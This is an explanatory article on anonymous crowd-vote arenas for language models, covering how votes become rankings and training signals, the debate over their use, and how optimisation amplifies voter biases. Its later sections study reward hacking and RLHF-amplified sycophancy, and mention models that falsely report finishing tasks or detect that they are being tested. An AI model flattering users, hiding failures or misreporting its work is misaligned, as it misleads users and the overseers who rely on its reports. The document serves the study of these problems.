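# Anonymous crowd votes on AI models as a training target and as an evaluation signal

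## How a blind vote becomes a rating or a training signal

In artificial intelligence, an arena is a public website where visitors write a prompt, read answers from two unnamed language models (the systems behind chatbots) and vote for the better one. The site's operator turns the votes into a ranking. The best-known arena is called Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, and AI companies routinely cite its rankings when they launch a model. If a company trains a model on the votes, or releases whichever version voters like best, the votes become a training target, meaning a quantity that training or selection tries to raise. If the company uses the votes only to find out how good a model is, they are an evaluation signal. Researchers and companies disagree about which of these uses is sound, partly because of how votes are converted into ratings and which data developers receive.

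A group named LMSYS at the University of California, Berkeley, started the site as a research project in the spring of 2023. Three months later it had collected about 53,000 votes on 22 models from 19,000 IP addresses, according to LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023). The project became a company in April 2025, with the Berkeley researchers Anastasios Angelopoulos, Wei-Lin Chiang and Ion Stoica as founders, and it now makes its money by selling evaluations to model developers and other firms, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). In the middle of 2026, the company reported more than 10 million monthly users, 700 million conversations and 82 million votes (Arena, 2026). Many of those conversations could not have led to a vote, because the site also lets people chat with a single model of their choice.

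### One comparison, from prompt to reveal

A visitor in "battle mode" types a prompt, and the site shows answers from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor can vote at once or keep talking to both models for a few more turns, an option already described in LMSYS's launch post, *Chatbot Arena* (2023). The visitor can vote for the left answer, the right answer, a tie, or "both are bad". Voters are unpaid, and LMArena tells them that there is no pressure to vote if they are unsure. The site reveals the models' names immediately after the vote, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the names appear count towards the ranking. In a separate mode, visitors pick two models by name; the company collects those votes for research and leaves them out of the scores.

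After the reveal, the visitor can continue the same conversation with two new models. The site gives both of them the winning answer from the previous round as part of the conversation. After a tie or a "both bad" vote, each new model inherits the answer from its own side of the screen. LMArena (2025) found that about 70% of votes were the first of their session, and that the longest session had 118 votes. The other 30% or so were less clean comparisons, because the models were continuing a conversation that other models had partly written. When LMArena counted these later votes along with the first ones, all of Google's Gemini models scored lower and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored higher.

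Arena also weights and restricts the random draw of models. Its policy of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires at least one publicly available model in every battle and two in at least a fifth of battles. Arena can draw new and leading models more often than others, and it reweights the votes afterwards to correct for this. A model enters the ranking once its score has settled, which takes at least 1,000 votes.

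### From votes to an arena score

Arena calculates its scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that gives every competitor one number for strength and derives from two such numbers the chance that one competitor beats the other. On the arena's scale it reads:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

R_A and R_B are the arena scores of models A and B. If A is 100 points ahead, the exponent is −100/400, or −0.25. Ten to that power is 0.56, so A should win 1/1.56, or 64%, of the comparisons that produce a winner. A lead of 30 points gives 1/1.84, or 54%.

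The scores at the top of the actual ranking are even closer. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary on a Chinese technology news site, lists the top ten text models at between 1507 and 1492 points for the week from 31 August to 6 September 2026. With a 15-point gap, voters comparing the first model with the tenth would choose the first 52% of the time.

The software fits the scores to all the votes at once using maximum likelihood, which means it finds the scores that would make the recorded votes most probable. If model A has been compared with B, and B with C, the fitted scores also imply odds for A against C, even if those two were never compared directly. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so the operator has to fix one model's score. LMArena fixed Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, an open model from 2023, at 1,114 points.

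The original formula has only winners and losers, so ties need a convention. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) explains that the site counts each win as two matches with the same result and each tie as one match won and one lost. A visitor who clicks "both bad" is judging absolute quality, but the formula has no term for that, so the vote cannot lower both scores together. Arena also adds terms for length and formatting to the formula, an adjustment called style control.

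### How firm the rankings are

When scores are this close, very few votes can decide the order. Huang and colleagues looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the leader in a public set of 57,477 arena votes. Testing every subset was infeasible, so they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models' scores, removed the most influential votes, and refitted all the scores to check the result. Removing two votes put OpenAI's GPT-4-1106-preview ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview, a later version of the same model. In both votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to a far weaker model, one ranked 43rd and the other 45th.

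But these were the two most damaging votes out of 57,477, and a random loss of data would almost never remove them. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) used the same votes and had to remove five, or reverse three, to change the leader. When they changed votes at random, the overall order hardly moved. Under a stricter test, in which the lower-ranked model must lead by more than the statistical uncertainty, they needed on average 13 times as many changes across their datasets.

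This weakness also appears outside crowd votes. Huang and colleagues found that removing 17 of 109,892 basketball games was enough to change the top team in an NBA ranking. They found one much sturdier ranking, from MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully written questions and expert judges. Its leader changed only after they removed 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7%. They suspect that the experts and the better questions explain this. The small number of models may also matter, since MT-bench compared only six, which leaves more room for wide gaps between them.

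Because of sampling error, it takes about 50 decided votes between two models to distinguish a 100-point gap from an even split at the usual 95% level, and about 2,000 to distinguish a 15-point gap. The top ten scores in the September ranking had margins of ±3 to ±11 points, so most of the order within that group was uncertain. A developer's claim to be first rather than fourth therefore means very little, but a 100-point lead would be well outside those margins.

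More votes would shrink those margins, but they would not fix a formula that fits badly. Giving each model a single number assumes that its results against unrelated models also determine its odds against related ones. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on 1.8 million arena votes in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*. Meta's Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their 7,797 decided battles, whereas their results against shared opponents implied 60.3%. The log-odds were 1.37 times what Bradley–Terry predicts for votes between versions of one model, 1.26 times for sizes of one generation, and 1.12 times for other models of one company. At 1.37, a predicted 55% becomes 57% and a predicted 70% becomes 76%.

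This is probably because near-copies agree on most things, so voters decide on the few details where one is better. A smaller set of votes from 2025 pointed the same way, with wider margins. The ranking barely changed when Bakshi and colleagues corrected for family ties. No model moved by more than 8 points, because about 89% of the votes were between unrelated models. The error mainly affects developers who use the published scores to judge how much better a new version is than the old one. About 260 direct votes between the two would estimate the win rate to within 3 percentage points.

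Bradley–Terry also assumes that the contest stays the same, as the rules of chess do, but arena prompts change. Russian prompts rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a critical audit whose first authors work at Cohere, a developer with its own models in the arena. A model that leaves the arena keeps a score based on the prompts used while it was there. Singh and colleagues simulated four models on two kinds of task, shifted the mix from one kind to the other, and withdrew one model halfway. The final ranking differed from the one produced when all four models stayed. They chose win rates that differed sharply between tasks, so the simulation shows that the problem can occur, but not how large it is in the real ranking. Reweighting votes cannot fix it, because that does not supply a retired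 model's answers to prompts it never received. Singh and colleagues also found that 205 of 243 public models had practically stopped appearing in battles, while the official list of retired models had only 47. Arena's 2026 policy promises a public record of all retirements.

### The same formula inside a reward model

Developers use the Bradley–Terry formula for training, too. A language model first learns to predict text. It then goes through post-training, which turns it into an assistant, and one common part of post-training starts from pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one. An arena vote is such a pair. From many pairs, developers train a reward model, a second neural network that reads a prompt and an answer and puts out a score, r(prompt, answer). For two answers a and b to the same prompt x, the assumption is:

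P(people prefer a to b) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(x, b) − r(x, a)))

The reward model uses the leaderboard's formula in different units. One unit of reward is worth about 174 arena points, and an answer that leads by one unit has a 73% chance of winning the vote. Training also follows the same fitting principle, adjusting the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

A leaderboard fit produces one number for each model, a few hundred in all, while a reward model scores any answer to any prompt, including answers no voter has read. It can do this only by learning which features of the text were associated with winning past votes. Correctness can raise the score if correct answers tended to win, and so can length if long answers did.

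The reward model then replaces the voters. The assistant writes several answers to a prompt, and the reward model scores each one. A reinforcement learning algorithm slightly adjusts the assistant's weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely and answers like the low-scoring ones less likely. This process repeats with new prompts for many thousands of rounds, without any further human votes. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because the reward model is reliable only for the kinds of answers people voted on.

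Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from 2023, does without the separate reward model. It works on the pairs themselves and compares the model in training with a frozen copy of its starting state. In place of r(x, a) it puts this quantity:

β × log(probability of a under the model now / probability of a under the frozen copy)

Here β is a constant that the developer sets. Suppose training has made the chosen answer twice as probable as it was at the start, and the rejected answer half as probable. With β at 0.1, the difference in reward is 0.1 × log 4, or 0.14, which the formula converts to a 53% chance that people prefer the chosen answer. The voter did prefer it, so training keeps widening the difference. Training through a reward model and training through DPO both count as preference optimisation, because both make the kind of answer that people chose more likely.

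It is still an open question whether the formula's misfit for sibling models carries over to reward models. Two answers from one model to the same prompt are about as closely related as answers can be, and Bakshi and colleagues suggest that votes on such pairs may also be more decisive than the formula predicts. Their evidence is thin so far. In a set of human choices between summaries, same-model pairs were 1.17 times as decisive as predicted, but the effect was not clear in the training portion of the data alone.

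### What developers receive and how they use it

An arena yields prompts, votes and rankings, and a developer can feed each of them back into a model in its own way.

Prompts are useful even without votes. A developer can collect them, get good answers from a strong model, and train its own model to imitate those answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. *VisionArena*, a dataset of 230,000 arena conversations about images, has been used this way. Singh and colleagues point out that a developer can also benefit from the prompts without training on them directly, for instance by adjusting the mix of other training data to match what arena visitors ask, or by generating similar artificial prompts.

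Training on votes means preference optimisation, with a reward model or with DPO. It requires the text of both answers and the voter's choice between them.

According to Singh and colleagues, a developer at the end of development typically has several finished candidates that excel at different tasks and perform about equally well overall, and it may choose one because that candidate has a clear lead in the arena. Arena's policy allows developers to test several unreleased versions under code names, and LMArena (2025) counted more than 300 evaluations of unreleased models in its first two years. Choosing a version changes no weights, and it uses much less of the information in the votes than training does, since a thousand or more votes on each candidate go into a single decision. It still makes the arena score a training target, because a developer who picks the version with the highest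 score is trying to raise that score, even if it ran the test only to measure the candidates.

How much data a developer gets depends on who runs the model. Many developers run their models on their own servers and receive the arena's requests through an interface (an API), so they see every prompt that visitors send to those models. A developer whose model runs on someone else's servers has to rely on public data, though Singh and colleagues report that such developers could also request 20% of the data from their own models' battles. Arena's policy of April 2026 no longer contains this rule. Entering more versions of a model also brings in more prompts. When Singh and colleagues went from one version to three, their share of the arena's prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. They estimated that Google had received 19.2% and OpenAI 20.4% of all arena data between January 2024 and April 2025. Arena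 disputed several figures in the paper, including the share of open models, which it put at 40.9% rather than the 8.8% it attributed to the paper.

Prompts reach a developer's servers automatically, but the developer gets votes only when the arena company shares them. Arena's *How It Works* tells visitors that the company shares some of their feedback with developers. Developers who test unreleased models receive conversation data along with the results, and customers of the paid evaluation service get what LMArena describes as representative samples of the feedback. The company removes personal details before sharing any of this data.

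Everyone else depends on the public releases. The table lists the main ones for text, with sizes from LMSYS, Oyarhoseini and colleagues, and Bakshi and colleagues.

| Release | Votes | Date | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33k | about 33,000 | published July 2023 | conversations and votes |
| 55k | 57,477 | published 2024 | conversations and votes, 64 models |
| 100k | 106,134 | votes from June to August 2024 | conversations and votes |
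| 140k | 135,634 | votes from April to July 2025 | conversations and votes, 53 models |
| Battle log | 1,799,991 | votes from April 2023 to August 2024 | model names and results only, 129 models |

Arena has also published the full history of its rankings. The battle log is by far the largest of these files. It is enough to recalculate a leaderboard, because that requires only the result of each battle, but it can't be used to train a reward model because it leaves out the models' answers. The four releases that include the answers contain about 330,000 votes, or 0.4% of the 82 million Arena has collected.

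## Three views of what crowd votes are for

People disagree about what developers should do with arena data. Arena's founders and a group of researchers who ran their own arena in 2026 want votes to rank models and to help developers improve them. Singh and colleagues value the votes as a measurement but think developers spoil it by aiming for a high score. Surge AI, a company that sells human-made data to AI developers, rejects the votes for both purposes because it thinks unpaid, anonymous voters of unknown expertise do not judge answers carefully enough.

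### Votes should rank models and improve them

This view starts from what assistants are for. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten AI agents each train an assistant, collected blind votes on the results, and gave each agent the votes on its own model for a second round of training. They reason that developers build such models to serve people, so "the ultimate test is whether users prefer them". In *Investing in LMArena*, Anjney Midha (2025) of the venture capital firm a16z gave a similar reason for backing LMArena, describing its mission as making sure that new capabilities "actually serve the people who use them".

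Wei-Lin Chiang, one of Arena's founders, gave a more technical reason in a 2024 interview, Latent Space's *In the Arena*. When someone asks a chatbot for an email or a story, there is no single correct answer. People also find it hard to give one text an absolute score, but easier to pick the better of two. Anastasios Angelopoulos, another founder, added that every new model writes new answers, which nobody can have graded in advance. Angelopoulos saw no way for a fixed benchmark to cover everything people use chatbots for, even if a team wrote an excellent test of historical facts and fifty tests of other abilities.

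A second weakness of fixed benchmarks is that once they are public, their questions can end up in training data, and a model can then score well from memory. Midha wrote that such tests are "contaminated the moment they're published". Arena visitors write new prompts every day, so a model can't have memorised them. In a 2026 Frontier Systems interview, *Anastasios Angelopoulos of Arena*, Angelopoulos concluded that this makes the arena "impossible to overfit". Overfitting here means improving on the data or test a developer trained for without improving on other tasks. In October 2026, Arena also argued that a fixed benchmark stops working once a model detects that it is being tested (IT之家, *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元*, 2026).

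Arena also argues that nobody can raise a score for long without a better model. In 2025, after Singh and colleagues had criticised developers for privately testing many versions of a model, Arena replied that "any non-trivial boost in Arena score has to come from substantial model improvements." If a developer tests five versions and releases the one with the highest score, that score is probably somewhat too high because of luck. The error would stay on a fixed benchmark, but in an arena new visitors keep voting after the release, and their votes gradually correct the score. If luck added 10 points over the first 1,000 votes, only about 1 of those points is left after 9,000 new votes, because the early votes are then a tenth of the total.

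But this only corrects for luck. If a developer makes answers longer because voters like long answers, new visitors will probably like them too, and the gain will last. Angelopoulos told Latent Space that voters are certainly biased, and that it is "not clear whether that's good or bad". The founders preferred to describe people's tastes without judging them. In 2024 they offered style control, which adjusts for length and formatting, as an option. Angelopoulos was reluctant to make it the default because that would put the founders' opinion into the ranking. Style control has been the default since May 2025, according to Huang, Wang and colleagues.

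These arguments support votes as a ranking, but the arena's operators have also offered them for years as a means of improving models. LMSYS (2024) wrote that it shared votes and a million prompts to support "research and model improvement", and LMArena's 2025 funding announcement promised developers user feedback "to help them improve their models". Chiang described RouteLLM, a project from the founders' own group that used arena preferences to decide which model should answer a question, and suggested training a reward model on more of the same data.

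Arena's founders have not been very specific about whether "improve" means training on the votes, choosing between versions, or just studying where a model loses. Huang, Wang and colleagues are explicit, because they handed over the votes for further training and regard this as what developers do after a release. They hope for a cycle in which people "help define what improvement means for the AI systems they use".

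One episode suggests that Arena does not mind developers tuning models for votes. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that it had customised to please voters. In a public statement, reproduced on the software developer Simon Willison's blog (2025), Arena faulted Meta for not making the customisation clearer. Arena also wrote in its reply to Singh and colleagues that helping developers identify their best models "is a good thing".

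The founders acknowledge limits to what the votes can show. "We represent the people that come and vote," Angelopoulos said in 2024, adding that they did not claim to represent the world. Those voters are unusually technical, and by the end of 2025 about a quarter of users wrote software for a living, according to Latent Space's *LMArena's $1.7B Vision*. In the Frontier Systems interview, Angelopoulos called votes one view of a model's capability among several and said the company was working on a separate grader for factual accuracy. Angelopoulos also conceded that people's dislike of refusals affects the rankings, and raised the idea of film-style age ratings, with models competing within each class.

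In October 2026 Arena introduced an alignment ranking, which covers whether models take actions nobody asked for, attribute statements to the wrong source, or falsely report that they have finished a task. So even the company that sells the votes now thinks developers and buyers need other measurements as well.

### Votes measure well until developers aim at them

Singh and colleagues start from Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". On this argument, arena votes are informative while developers build models for other purposes, because a better model will tend to win more votes. Once developers build models to win votes, they may find an easier way to win them than making the model better. The score then rises faster than quality, and at worst it rises with no improvement in quality. Since researchers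 and investors follow the leaderboard, they may put their effort and money into the wrong things.

The critics do not want to abolish arenas. Singh and colleagues credit Chatbot Arena with filling a critical gap when multiple-choice tests no longer reflected how people used AI, and they note that an arena can, in principle, keep up with new uses. Singh, Nan and colleagues wrote in their slides for NeurIPS 2025, a large machine learning conference, that user-facing evaluation "done right" can provide a valuable signal.

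They are less consistent about how much damage developers have already done. In the abstract, they state that private testing and unequal access to data "result in overfitting" to the arena, but in the introduction they write only that developers may be overfitting. Their direct evidence on training is a fine-tuning experiment in which more arena data raised a model's win rate on a test built from arena prompts.

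The introduction to their paper ends with five recommendations, which they call urgent. Some distinguish between proprietary models, open-weight models (whose trained parameters anyone can download) and fully open-source models (whose developers typically also publish the training data and code). The table shows each recommendation beside Arena's 2025 reply.

| Recommendation | Arena's reply |
|---|---|
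| Publish the score of every version tested, permanently, with no retraction | Arena publishes scores only for publicly available models. If a developer tested more than ten versions in parallel, the score is provisional until 2,000 new votes have come in |
| Set a public limit on private versions, for example three at a time per developer | All developers may test several versions, as far as capacity allows |
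| Remove equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models, for example the lowest 30% of each | Arena will explain more clearly how it retires models, but it offered no quota |
| Choose pairs of models so that each vote reduces uncertainty as much as possible | Arena shows the best models more often to improve the experience for users |
| List every model that has left the arena | Arena will mark retired models |

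None of the five discourages training on arena data. Singh and colleagues also accept private testing, because it lets the community try models still in development and keeps the models anonymous until release. They object to developers testing dozens of versions and showing only the best result. Equal removals and fairer sampling would give some developers more arena data. In the period Singh and colleagues studied, models from OpenAI or Google appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, about ten times the highest share for the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit developer of open models.

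Of the recommendations, publishing every score would do the most to protect the measurement, because developers could no longer hide versions that did badly. It is also the furthest from Arena's practice. Arena (2026) now lets a developer list a model before its release if the developer publicly commits to making it available within two weeks of the score. Publication in these cases depends on the developer's willingness to commit, whereas Singh and colleagues wanted the score of every submitted model published automatically.

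Instead of a ban, another critic, the machine learning researcher Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, proposed in *How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?* (2025) that Arena release all its data. Dominguez-Olmedo is concerned about "training on the test task", which means preparing a model for the kind of task in a test without necessarily having seen the questions. Fresh prompts do not prevent this, because a developer with a million old arena prompts can learn what visitors tend to ask and like to read, and future visitors will probably be similar. If every developer had all the data, none would have the advantage of having more. Dominguez-Olmedo thinks the release would make the leaderboard fairer and force people to consider whether they care who is at the top.

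A stricter view is that developers should use votes only for measurement and not train on arena data at all. This follows naturally from Goodhart's law, but neither Singh and colleagues nor Dominguez-Olmedo proposed it. Such a rule would be hard to enforce because outsiders cannot inspect training sets. It would also leave developers free to release whichever version scored highest.

### Casual votes are a poor guide for either use

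Surge AI thinks the votes were never a good measurement. Its essay on LMArena opens by comparing the site to a medical system that ranks doctors by the votes of average internet users who have listened for two seconds. Surge says Arena visitors skim two answers and click on their favourite without checking facts. It adds that they have no incentive to be thoughtful, and that the site does not remove people who repeatedly vote for made-up claims. Surge reviewed 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them.

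If voters skim, a developer can win them over with whatever catches the eye. Surge lists long answers, bold headings, bullet points and emojis as the easiest ways to climb the ranking. It regards the customised Llama 4 Maverick as the predictable outcome, and it expects an industry that optimises for these votes to produce models "optimized for hallucination-plus-formatting". (A hallucination is a false statement that a model has made up.)

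Better rules would not satisfy Surge. Even if Arena adopted all five of Singh and colleagues' recommendations and developers stopped training on arena data, the ranking would be a fair, undistorted summary of votes that Surge considers careless. Surge also compares style control and similar statistical corrections to alchemy, because they are meant to turn bad input into rigorous evaluation. It quotes the independent writer Gwern, who suggested that the LMArena team should reflect on "whether it is still worth running at all".

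Surge calls for rigorous evaluation, accountability and leaders who put accuracy before marketing, but does not name a replacement for crowd votes. Trained experts would be the obvious candidates, since most of Surge's complaints are about things a paid, supervised evaluator could do differently. An employer can check an expert's credentials, require fact-checking, and dismiss someone who keeps missing errors.

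Clémentine Fourrier of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, raised a milder objection in an earlier Latent Space episode, that arena votes are not a reproducible measurement. Nobody knows who voted or why, and the same person might choose differently on another day. Averaging many votes reduces the effect of random changes of mind, but it doesn't correct mistakes that most voters share, which are the kind Surge complains about.

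Arena's founders answer that experts already use the site. Angelopoulos told Frontier Systems that the same method could serve doctors, lawyers and financial specialists, that many experts ask sophisticated questions on the arena, and that developers report a high-quality signal from their votes. He accepted that choosing between two answers may not suit the way experts work, and said Arena was testing a mode that draws feedback from people's work with a single agent. *Beyond Leaderboards*, a podcast episode by Midha, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2025), includes a discussion of why benchmarks written only by experts are no longer enough.

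Paying experts is a realistic way to measure a model, but a much more expensive way to produce preference data on Arena's scale. Mercor, which supplies professionals to grade AI answers, charges developers $60 to $200 an hour for doctors, lawyers and people with doctorates, according to *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs* by the investment research firm Sacra. If an expert took five minutes over each comparison, the 1,000 votes that Arena requires before it ranks a model would cost between $5,000 and about $17,000, which a large developer could easily afford. Replacing all 82 million votes on the same terms would cost between $410 million and $1.4 billion.

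### What each party stands to gain

Arena sells evaluations to the developers it ranks, a service it launched in September 2025. By June 2026 its annualised revenue (the current rate of sales projected over a full year) had reached $100 million. The Next Web reported that this was more than three times the December figure. Customers pay for what they use, so the income is not guaranteed to recur. Sacra says the charges depend on how many battles, votes and prompts a customer consumes. Arena therefore earns more when developers find more uses for votes, such as improving their models.

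Its investors share that interest. In October 2026 Arena raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January, according to HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). One of the two lead investors was Lightspeed, whose partner Bucky Moore had called arena data "an indispensable ingredient to how frontier labs improve their products" in LMArena's 2025 announcement. Midha also has ties to the company, having set up a legal entity for the project and given it grants before the founders had decided to start a business. Midha later co-hosted the Frontier Systems interview in which Angelopoulos called the arena impossible to overfit.

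Arena's business also gives it a reason to protect the ranking. "Every game needs a ref," Angelopoulos said in that interview, arguing that customers cannot rely on developers to report their own results. He has described the public leaderboard as a charity, where developers cannot pay to be listed or removed. Sacra's *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model* argues that the leaderboard is Arena's core asset, so a loss of trust would hurt Arena more than it would hurt rivals with other products. These safeguards address the sale of places on the leaderboard, but they do not stop a customer from buying detailed feedback about its models' weaknesses and using it to win more votes.

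Singh and colleagues also had a stake in the ranking, which they disclosed. Eight of the thirteen worked at Cohere or its research arm, Cohere Labs, and some had submitted models to the arena, including Command R, Command A and Aya Expanse. The study grew out of that experience. In late 2024 they noticed that Aya Expanse seemed to appear in fewer battles than proprietary models. They asked the organisers why, and learned during the discussions that some developers were testing many versions privately. Fairer sampling and equal removals would benefit Cohere because its submitted models were open-weight. A ninth author worked at the Allen Institute for AI, which also had models in the arena.

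Arena replied that Cohere had tested nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues explain that they launched private versions as part of the study, to find out how much a developer could gain, and that Cohere had done no private testing before then. The exchange concerns motives and fairness and does not affect the argument that a developer can distort a ranking by reporting only its best result.

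Surge competes with free votes because developers pay it for data and judgements from people it recruits. They would have more reason to do so if they stopped trusting casual voters. Sacra groups Surge with Mercor as companies whose public benchmarks help them sell research, data or evaluation products. An essay attacking the best-known source of free judgements is good advertising for such a company, whether or not the criticism is right.

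Huang, Wang and colleagues have a less obvious interest. They ran their own arena and did not sell its votes. Two of them work at Hugging Face, including Thomas Wolf, a co-founder. The company served some of the models during the experiment and hosts the versions the team released.

### Four questions of fact

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much a user's taste should count when it conflicts with an expert's judgement. But much of it depends on four questions that experiments can address.

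One question is whether gains from arena data transfer to other work. Arena-style prompts are mostly short and self-contained. If training on them also makes a model better at long programming jobs or at analysing documents, developers have a good reason to use the data, even if the training makes the leaderboard less informative. A model that improves only on arena-style prompts has overfitted, as Singh and colleagues fear.

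Surge's case depends mainly on how often casual voters agree with experts. If they agree often, free votes would be a bargain for many purposes. A disagreement would show that the casual voters were wrong only if the experts had spotted errors, rather than simply having different tastes.

Training on crowd votes could also affect a model's honesty. An honest model can be mistaken, but it does not state what it has reason to think false. Arena votes record which answer people prefer, which The Next Web (2026) noted is different from which answer is factually correct. A model trained on votes might learn to flatter users or hide its failures if voters reward such answers. Style control would not remove that incentive, since a false answer can be as short and plain as a true one.

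Finally, training on votes may affect calibration, the match between how confident a model sounds and how often it is right. Surge claims that in arena votes "confidence beats accuracy". If Surge is right, training on votes would make models sound sure of answers they often get wrong, and users would lose one of the few cues they have for deciding when to check an answer.

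## What happens to a vote-based score when developers optimise it

Voters' biases do more harm the harder developers optimise for the score. If voters like friendly closing lines, for example, a few models normally gain some undeserved points. When developers choose or train models to win votes, such lines become more common because they are easier to produce than better answers.

This is an example of Goodhart's law. Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) dates the better-known wording about measures and targets to 1996. AI researchers call the measure a proxy. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines a proxy as flawed whenever it fails to rank answers in the same order as the true objective. Crowd votes are flawed in that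 sense, but so is nearly every other test, and Goodhart's law does not predict how much quality a developer loses by optimising for one. Simple arithmetic gives a rough idea of the loss.

### Choosing the best of 20 versions

Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a model. Each version's arena score is the sum of its quality and its appeal, where appeal means anything that wins votes without making the answers better. Quality and appeal are independent, and each has a standard deviation of 20 points across the versions. The standard deviation of the score is then √(20² + 20²), or about 28.3 points. The highest of 20 random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the developer can expect the highest-scoring version to score 1.87 × 28.3, or about 53 points, above the average version.

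Only part of this gain is quality. When both parts follow bell curves, Gao and colleagues show that the expected gain in quality is:

gain in quality = gain in score × (variance of quality) / (variance of quality + variance of appeal)

Quality accounts for 53 × 400/800, or about 26 points, of the gain here, and appeal accounts for the rest. The developer has still done well, since a random choice would have gained nothing, but anyone who reads all 53 points as quality overestimates the improvement by a factor of two. A developer who could measure quality directly would have gained 37 points of quality.

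The result depends on how much the versions differ in appeal, not on how strong the voters' taste is. If every version has a friendly closing line, voters' taste for such lines cannot affect the choice. The result also depends on how much the versions differ in quality. Final candidates often perform about equally well overall. If their quality has a spread of only 5 points while appeal keeps its spread of 20, the highest-scoring of 20 versions now gains 39 points in score but only about 2 in quality. Votes are therefore least useful for choosing between versions that are nearly equally good, which is when a developer is most likely to want them.

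In practice the score also includes luck, because each version gets a limited number of votes. After 1,000 decided votes, the spread due to luck is about 11 points. In the original example, the winner then appears to be 57 points above average, with 25 points from quality, 25 from appeal and 7 from luck. New votes gradually remove the 7 points of luck but not the 25 of appeal.

Statisticians call the lucky part the winner's curse, and fixed benchmarks are subject to it too. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) studied the scores of 173 models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, and estimated that the top score of 79.2% was 0.9 percentage points too high. The record on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, 7 of them by less than 0.9 points. The inflation shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes about four times as many.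 An easier way to expose it is to choose the winner on one half of the data and score it on the other. When Xu and colleagues did this on 14 benchmarks, the leaders' original scores were off by 2.4 points on average. An arena could protect against the same problem by counting only the votes that arrive after a developer has made its choice.

### Training on a mild taste

When developers use votes to choose between versions of a model, they can only select behaviour that one version already has. Training on votes changes the model's behaviour, and it can turn a small preference among voters into something the model does almost every time.

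Reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting and direct preference optimisation both aim at the same optimum. They look for the model with the highest average reward after subtracting β times its distance from the starting model. Researchers measure that distance as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability and grows as their probabilities move apart. The solution is:

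p(answer) ∝ p_ref(answer) · e^(r/β)

Here p_ref is the answer's probability under the starting model, r is its reward, and ∝ means "proportional to". A small β lets training change the starting model a lot.

Suppose two answers differ only in a friendly closing line, and the one with the line wins 62% of the votes. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the line adds log(0.62/0.38), or about 0.5, to the reward. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the line by e^(0.5/0.1) = e^5, or about 148. If a model added the line to 10% of its answers before training, the odds rise from 1:9 to 148:9, and the line then appears in 94% of answers. If it started at 1%, it would end up at 60%.

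Voters preferred the answer without the line in 38% of the comparisons, but hardly any users of the trained model will see such an answer. The developer's choice of β determines how common the line becomes. With β at 1, the odds of an answer including it would rise by a factor of only 1.65, from 10% of answers to 15%.

The factor of 148 applies to an ideal case in which the reward model has learned the voters' taste exactly and training reaches the optimum. Real training only approximates this, and a run that stops early will amplify the habit less. Training also cannot amplify a trait that the starting model never shows.

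A test has supported the direction of the effect. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved that training makes a trait more common if it tends to go with a large e^(r/β) among the starting model's answers. They then studied sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of truth. They took many questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, generated 64 replies to each that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored the replies with public reward models. The replies that agreed had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

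Shapira and colleagues next had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of replies grew, agreement became more common on the questions where the reward favoured it and less common on the others. So optimisation also strengthens good habits that voters reward. If 62% of voters preferred answers that correct a mistake, optimisation would, by the same arithmetic, make corrections nearly certain.

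### When more optimisation makes the answers worse

In the example with 20 versions, optimising the score was wasteful but never harmful, because quality still rose with the score. Quality can fall if a rare kind of answer is bad but has a high reward. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small numerical example in which a model has three possible answers to a prompt. It gives a good answer (quality 0.9, reward 0.62) 49% of the time, a mediocre one (quality 0.6, reward 0.48) another 49% of the time, and a gimmick (quality 0.4, reward 0.64) the remaining 2%. The reward ranks the two common answers correctly, so it seems reliable on ordinary output. Putting these numbers into the formula for the optimum gives the following results.

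| β | Share of gimmicks | Average reward | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| 0.03 | 7% | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.63 | 0.55 |

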